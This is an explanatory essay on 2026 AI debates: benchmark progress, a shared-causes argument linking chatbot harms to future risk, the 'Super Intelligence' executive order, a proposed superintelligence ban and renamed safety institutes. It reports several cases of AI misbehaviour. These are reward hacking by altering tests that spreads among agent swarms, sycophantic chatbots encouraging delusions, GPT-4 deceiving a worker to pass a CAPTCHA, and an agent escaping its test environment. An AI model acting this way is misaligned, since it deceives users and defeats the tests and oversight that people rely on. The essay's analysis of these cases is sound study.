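The earlier figures come from the papers that introduced the two tests, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new ARC-AGI-3 results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Anthropic gives the exam score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The count of mathematical problems comes from the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. The most famous new result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved it, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*.

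ARC-AGI-3 is especially relevant because it tests something close to inferring unstated rules, a skill for which GPT-5 got no points. Language models have since solved unfamiliar problems, which disproves the 2025 argument that they could only repeat what they had read.

It is harder to judge whether the 76 percent were right. They doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI, and developers did more than scale. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Whether those algorithms count as "current approaches" depends on what each researcher had in mind. Success on theorems and puzzles, whose answers a computer can check, also doesn't show that a model can run a school. The survey records what researchers thought in early 2025, but it is a poor guide to what they would say now, because several of the reasons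 for doubt have since weakened.

### Shared causes

Some people who connect today's AI with future dangers are neither muddling words nor extending a trend. They believe that present failures and future dangers have the same causes:

1. Developers train a model by rewarding whatever scores well on some measure, such as users' approval or passing a test.
2. The measure only approximates what the developers want.
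3. So models learn some behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted.
4. More capable models trained in the same way will find more of it, including behaviour with worse effects or that is harder to notice.

On this view a lawyer suing over a chatbot and a researcher worried about extinction are working on the same fault at different stages.

The state lawsuits of 2026 are a possible example. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that eight US attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Florida had sued in June. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and no court has ruled on the claims. Training could plausibly cause such behaviour, because people tend to rate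 agreement highly, and a model trained on their ratings learns to agree, even with someone who believes he is being followed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) examines another unwanted behaviour, reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating, for instance by altering a test instead of fixing the program it checks. Vaid reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour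 cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

These agents would have passed a test given to each one separately, which is how models are tested under both the Hendrycks definition and DeepMind's profile. For people who fear that future AI systems will work together against their overseers, this is a small, present-day example of bad behaviour spreading among agents. People who don't believe in superintelligence also have reason to want it fixed, because companies already use teams of agents to write software.

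However, failures with the same cause can differ greatly in scale. Rust weakens garden gates and bridges by the same chemistry, but a rusty gate is no evidence that a bridge is about to fall. To judge that, an engineer would need to know the bridge's load, the thickness of its steel and how often anyone inspects it. Likewise, suppose that one in ten million chatbot conversations contributes to serious harm and that people hold a billion conversations a day. The resulting 100 cases a day would be a grave harm that deserves a remedy, but they would not show that any single failure could kill millions.

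Anyone who cites chatbot failures as evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe has to show whether failures become rarer or more frequent as models become more capable, and whether people can still catch them and undo the damage. Experiments can partly answer these questions for the next generation of models, but they provide less evidence about machines far more capable than that.

The argument also covers only some of the harms on each side's list. When managers use software to cheat workers out of wages, one of Hanna and Bender's examples, the software is doing what the managers want, so a badly chosen reward is not the cause. The same would be true if an obedient model helped a terrorist. The useful remedies for these cases are laws, inspections and limits on access, and better training of models will help only slightly.

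### Fast progress, slow institutions

By late 2026 some of the best-known critics of the idea of AGI no longer disputed the pace of AI progress. On 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They were announcing STABL, a research organisation to study what happens next.

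Kapoor and his co-writers chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles outside the technology, such as regulation, professional habits and the slowness of large organisations. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously. Kapoor and his co-writers say the same of some of the industry's strongest critics, who think the main way to keep society safe is to slow the technology down. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and try to protect existing institutions from change. STABL's founders want to take both seriously and think too few people do.

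Kapoor and his co-writers use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic answers that the delay comes from clinical trials, which last for years whatever a computer suggests, rather than from finding drugs. They think the sceptic is right about the obstacle, but they would also ask how to make drug testing faster without making it less safe, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations.

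Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do research projects and write them up, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is a reason to doubt that AI will soon take over all of AI research, which most forecasts of an explosion in capabilities depend on. But this is evidence about the agents of 2026, and AI systems can improve quickly. In March, systems failed almost every ARC-AGI-3 puzzle, and by November their successors had solved most of them. Kapoor and colleagues seem aware of this, since they take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and plan to repeat the test as agents improve.

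They disagree with the companies and many safety researchers mainly about remedies. If capable models will be widely available whatever anyone does, making each model behave well is only part of the job, and they call society's resilience the most neglected part. Building resilience would mean, for example, repairing software before criminals find the flaws and keeping hospitals running when their computers fail. Resilience helps most against harms from which people can recover. It would do little in a disaster that nobody survived, so anyone deciding how much to spend on it still has to judge how likely such a disaster is.

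## The 2026 United States order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new name applied to existing systems, while researchers were arguing over what a machine must do to count as AGI.

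The order applies to letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes the order's statement of policy, under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in the settings it covers. An executive order cannot rewrite laws Congress has passed, so statutes keep the old wording. Existing regulations, contracts, grants and archives also keep it.

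### Where the name came from

Trump had announced the change a week earlier at the United Nations, where he said that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that in the same speech he promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in". Listeners who took the term as a new name for AI would have heard ordinary support for an industry, but those who knew it from Nick Bostrom's book would have heard a promise to speed up the development of a machine that far exceeds every human mind. Walker asked the White House whether Trump meant the older idea and got no immediate answer.

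The order gives two reasons for the new name: today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and the leading systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human thought. A White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies mere copying, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

Public relations probably mattered too. Walker notes that Trump took up the idea amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs, as advisers warned him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, saw real concern in the White House that the backlash could "stifle one of the key drivers of economic growth", according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026).

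Jensen Huang of Nvidia led the push for the name outside government. He used it repeatedly at a White House panel and corrected himself when he said "AI", adding, "I am going to get good at this" (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*). The choice is odd because he puts the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, and "superintelligence" is the usual word for the machine people fear will end it. It makes more sense given that he sells the chips, because the name makes the product sound impressive.

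Stanciuc reports that the signature page Trump posted online also carried the names of six technology leaders, including Huang, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. In 2018 Musk had rebuked Steven Pinker for confusing a car's AI with general AI, and the order gives both the same name. But the six had just come from lunch with the president, so their signatures are better evidence of their wish to stay on good terms with him than of their views on definitions.

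### The legal definition

For now, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of Title 15 of the United States Code already calls artificial intelligence. The section comes from a 2020 law on AI research. To meet its definition, a thing must have four features:

1. It is a machine-based system.
2. It can work towards objectives that people have defined.
3. It makes predictions, recommendations or decisions.
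4. These influence a real or virtual environment.

The full text in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* also describes how such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options.

This definition does not refer to how intelligent a system is. The new name therefore covers exactly what the old one did, and no company gains or loses a legal duty because of it. The law firm Wiley advises clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes federal terminology, not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

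The order does change how agencies describe their systems. In 2024 federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, many of them as modest as sorting documents. If an agency published the same list today, it would call them uses of Super Intelligence, although none would involve a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact and to consider whether it should replace the existing one. No proposed text appears to have become public by early December, but Kratsios only had to submit one, so a draft may exist inside the government. Newsweek's 6 December review of the change, Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the borrowed definition.

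If Kratsios keeps the broad definition, a spam filter will legally count as Super Intelligence. If he limits the term to the most capable models, agencies will need another word for the rest of the software that the broad definition covers, because the order bars them from using "AI".

### Four systems under three definitions

The new name matters more because some people are trying to ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially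 all cognitive tasks".

That is close to Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom doesn't specify which humans he means there, and this matters because a current model already does better than the average adult on most written exams. In a 1998 essay, he compared superintelligence to the best human brains in practically every field. If he means the best humans here too, the two definitions hardly differ.

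Four examples show how far both are from the order's meaning: a spam filter, a bank's credit-scoring model, a current frontier model such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and an imaginary machine far better than anyone at every mental task.

| | The order, through 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Bostrom | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No |
| Credit-scoring model | Yes | No | No |
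| Current frontier model | Yes | No | No |
| Machine far better than people at everything | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| What a ban would stop | Nearly all machine learning | Nothing in use today | Work on building such a machine, until the conditions are met |

The spam filter meets the legal definition. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox, it predicts whether each message is junk, and its decision changes the inbox, which is a virtual environment. A filter that uses a handwritten list of forbidden words might not qualify, because it does not build a model through automated analysis. The credit-scoring model also meets the definition, because it predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and that prediction affects a real environment by influencing whether a family gets a house. Each system does only one job, so neither comes close to meeting the other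 two definitions.

Frontier models come closer to qualifying as superintelligence. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and on some tasks they clearly exceed the best people. But GPT-6.2 Astra still loses points on the standard version of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, all of which people can solve, and Kapoor and his colleagues found AI agents weak at open-ended research. Models this uneven do not meet a standard of "virtually all domains" or "essentially all cognitive tasks", however good they are at mathematics.

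The legal definition mentions objectives that people have defined, so the imaginary machine might seem to fall outside it if it chose its own goals. The one system that everybody would call a superintelligence would then not legally be Super Intelligence. A court would probably reject this reading, because the definition depends on whether a system *can* work towards human objectives, not whether it always does, and such a machine certainly could.

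If Congress banned superintelligence without defining it and a court used the order's meaning, email providers would have to switch off their filters and banks would have to go back to scoring applicants by hand. Under Bostrom's definition, the same law would affect no product on sale. Real bills define their own terms, so a court is unlikely to face this choice, and the confusion is more likely to affect public argument. An opponent of a ban could say that Super Intelligence has sorted our email for years without hurting anyone, so there is no reason to prohibit it. The premise is true in the order's sense, but people who want a ban use the word for a different kind of system.

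### The bill to ban it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who had announced their plan earlier in September, unveiled their bill the day after Trump's UN speech. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public. In December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress for the pause and the ban.

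The two halves of the bill's definition cover different things. A program that could only design viruses might be able to destroy humanity without exceeding people at anything else. Bostrom would not call that program a superintelligence, but the bill would ban it. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent extinction, though the bill uses the word more broadly than Bostrom does.

Any ban on development also has to take effect before the banned system exists, and the October 2025 statement does not specify when. A company could train a series of models, truthfully saying each time that the model was not yet superintelligent, until it built one that was. Sanders and Casar deal with this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their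 own functions.

Some of these precursors, read literally, already exist. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 told a worker on an odd-jobs website that it had poor eyesight, to get him to solve a puzzle meant to keep machines out. AI companies restrict their best models' answers about dangerous pathogens because they think the models could help someone make a weapon. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it clearly does not cover spam filters or credit-scoring models. But depending on how regulators measured deception or help with weapons, it could ban frontier models now on sale, which a voter who had heard only that it banned superintelligence would not expect.

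Sanders also made a nuclear comparison, saying that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Unlike the bomb, Chernobyl was an accident at a civilian plant. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that it might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, which is terrible but far short of extinction. Governments responded by making reactors safer, and most kept using nuclear power. The comparison therefore fits the bill's licensing rules better than its ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but thought "a more measured approach" was necessary.

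If Congress also adopted Trump's terminology, federal law might fund scientists to work on Super Intelligence while forbidding them to develop superintelligence. Wiley expects the White House to seek changes to several laws, including the one that supports federal AI research. The two terms differ only in capitalization and a space, so they sound the same when spoken, and journalists already write them interchangeably. Walker printed Trump's spoken words at the UN as "super intelligence", while Roll Call printed them as "superintelligence".

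### Refusals and mixed usage

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded within a day by ordering state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology" in Washington. A company that sells one chatbot to both governments may therefore have to call it SI in one bid and AI in the other. Wiley warns of similar mismatches with international standards and companies' own compliance rules. For now this is an irritation, since both terms cover much the same things, but it would become a real problem if Congress changed the federal definition and California kept its own.

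Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence, except for frontier models that reach or come "close to" the "high bar" of superintelligence. His usage is nearer to the term's usual meaning than the order's is, but "close to" is vague enough that an enthusiast could say the best models already qualify.

Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Giella found that federal agencies have mostly complied with the order, though not thoroughly. A State Department web page describes Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced grants to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in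 their names, including MAESTRO, the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization.

This is probably just the untidiness of any renaming, as with the Gulf of America and the Department of War. But this new name can be confusing, because "superintelligence" already meant machines cleverer than people, while there was no other Gulf of America. The administration's Super Intelligence Task Force, for example, sounds like a body that prepares for such machines, but it has recently been announcing guidance on AI compliance.

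### Will the name change minds?

Trump's own polls are poor evidence that people wanted the change. More than 50,000 people voted in one on his Truth Social account, and 65 percent chose "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The voters were people who follow the president online, and the poll had no option to keep the old name. Walker reports that "superior" won at least one other Trump poll. Stan, citing a YouGov poll from the week of the order, writes that the public has not followed Huang in adopting the term.

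New names can affect opinion. In an experiment published in 2011, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues asked some Americans whether "global warming" was happening and others whether "climate change" was. Among Republicans, 44 percent agreed that global warming was happening and 60 percent agreed that climate change was, while Democrats' answers hardly differed. The wording mattered to people who already had unwelcome associations with one of the terms. Trump mocked the change from "global warming" to "climate change" in his UN speech.

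"Superintelligence" has unwelcome associations too, at least for people who know the word from films or warnings about extinction. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64 percent of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. This is only weak evidence of how people would react to the White House's term, because the institute campaigns for a ban and "superhuman AI" is a slightly different phrase. Still, the new name seems unlikely to make people who dislike a nearby data centre like it any better.

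### Does "artificial intelligence" undersell the technology?

The defenders' best argument is about accuracy. "Artificial" can mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light, or it can mean imitation, as in artificial flowers. Anyone who hears the second meaning may conclude that a machine only imitates problem-solving. That belief is now badly out of date, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still a real proof if a model helps produce it.

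The historical claim in the order is weaker. John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He and three colleagues wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and "improve themselves". In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had attended the workshop, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Today's systems far exceed what anyone could build in the 1950s, but they have not yet done everything McCarthy and Simon envisioned.

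Guy Zidkia, the head of mylo AI, offered Giella a different defence. He said that the term "acknowledges the direction" in which the technology is already moving, from specialised programs towards systems that surpass people in many fields. He may well be right about the direction, but if we also use the term for every less capable system, we have no separate word for the systems that do surpass people. An official who wanted to warn the president that a laboratory was about to build one would have to explain how it differed from software such as a spam filter.

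A larger problem is that all this praise is for frontier systems, while the definition covers every system that makes predictions. An argument based on the Riemann hypothesis does not justify renaming a credit-scoring model. At most, the defenders' argument supports giving the best models a separate name, which is roughly what Lieu said Congress might do. The term "frontier AI" already distinguishes those models without implying that they surpass people at everything.

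### When "safety" became "security"

Britain and the United States had made smaller changes to official AI vocabulary in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. In June the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the American change as a break with "censorship and regulations".

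| | What changed in the work | What carried on under the new name |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Bias and free speech officially left its remit; a new team took on criminal misuse | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks; research on loss of control |
| US institute | More attention to rivals' AI and to resisting foreign rules on American companies | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
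| "Super Intelligence" order | Nothing | Everything |

In Britain the change was smaller than the new name suggested. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. In July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, a central concern of AI safety. The American centre kept testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also took on new work following its new priorities. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones.

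"Security" usually suggests protection from an attacker, and "safety" protection from accidents as well. Both words cover a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a virus. "Security" fits less well when a model breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's experimental agent did in 2026, because no outsider attacked anything. Someone who judged the British institute by its new name might assume it had stopped working on such cases, but it had just found more money for them.
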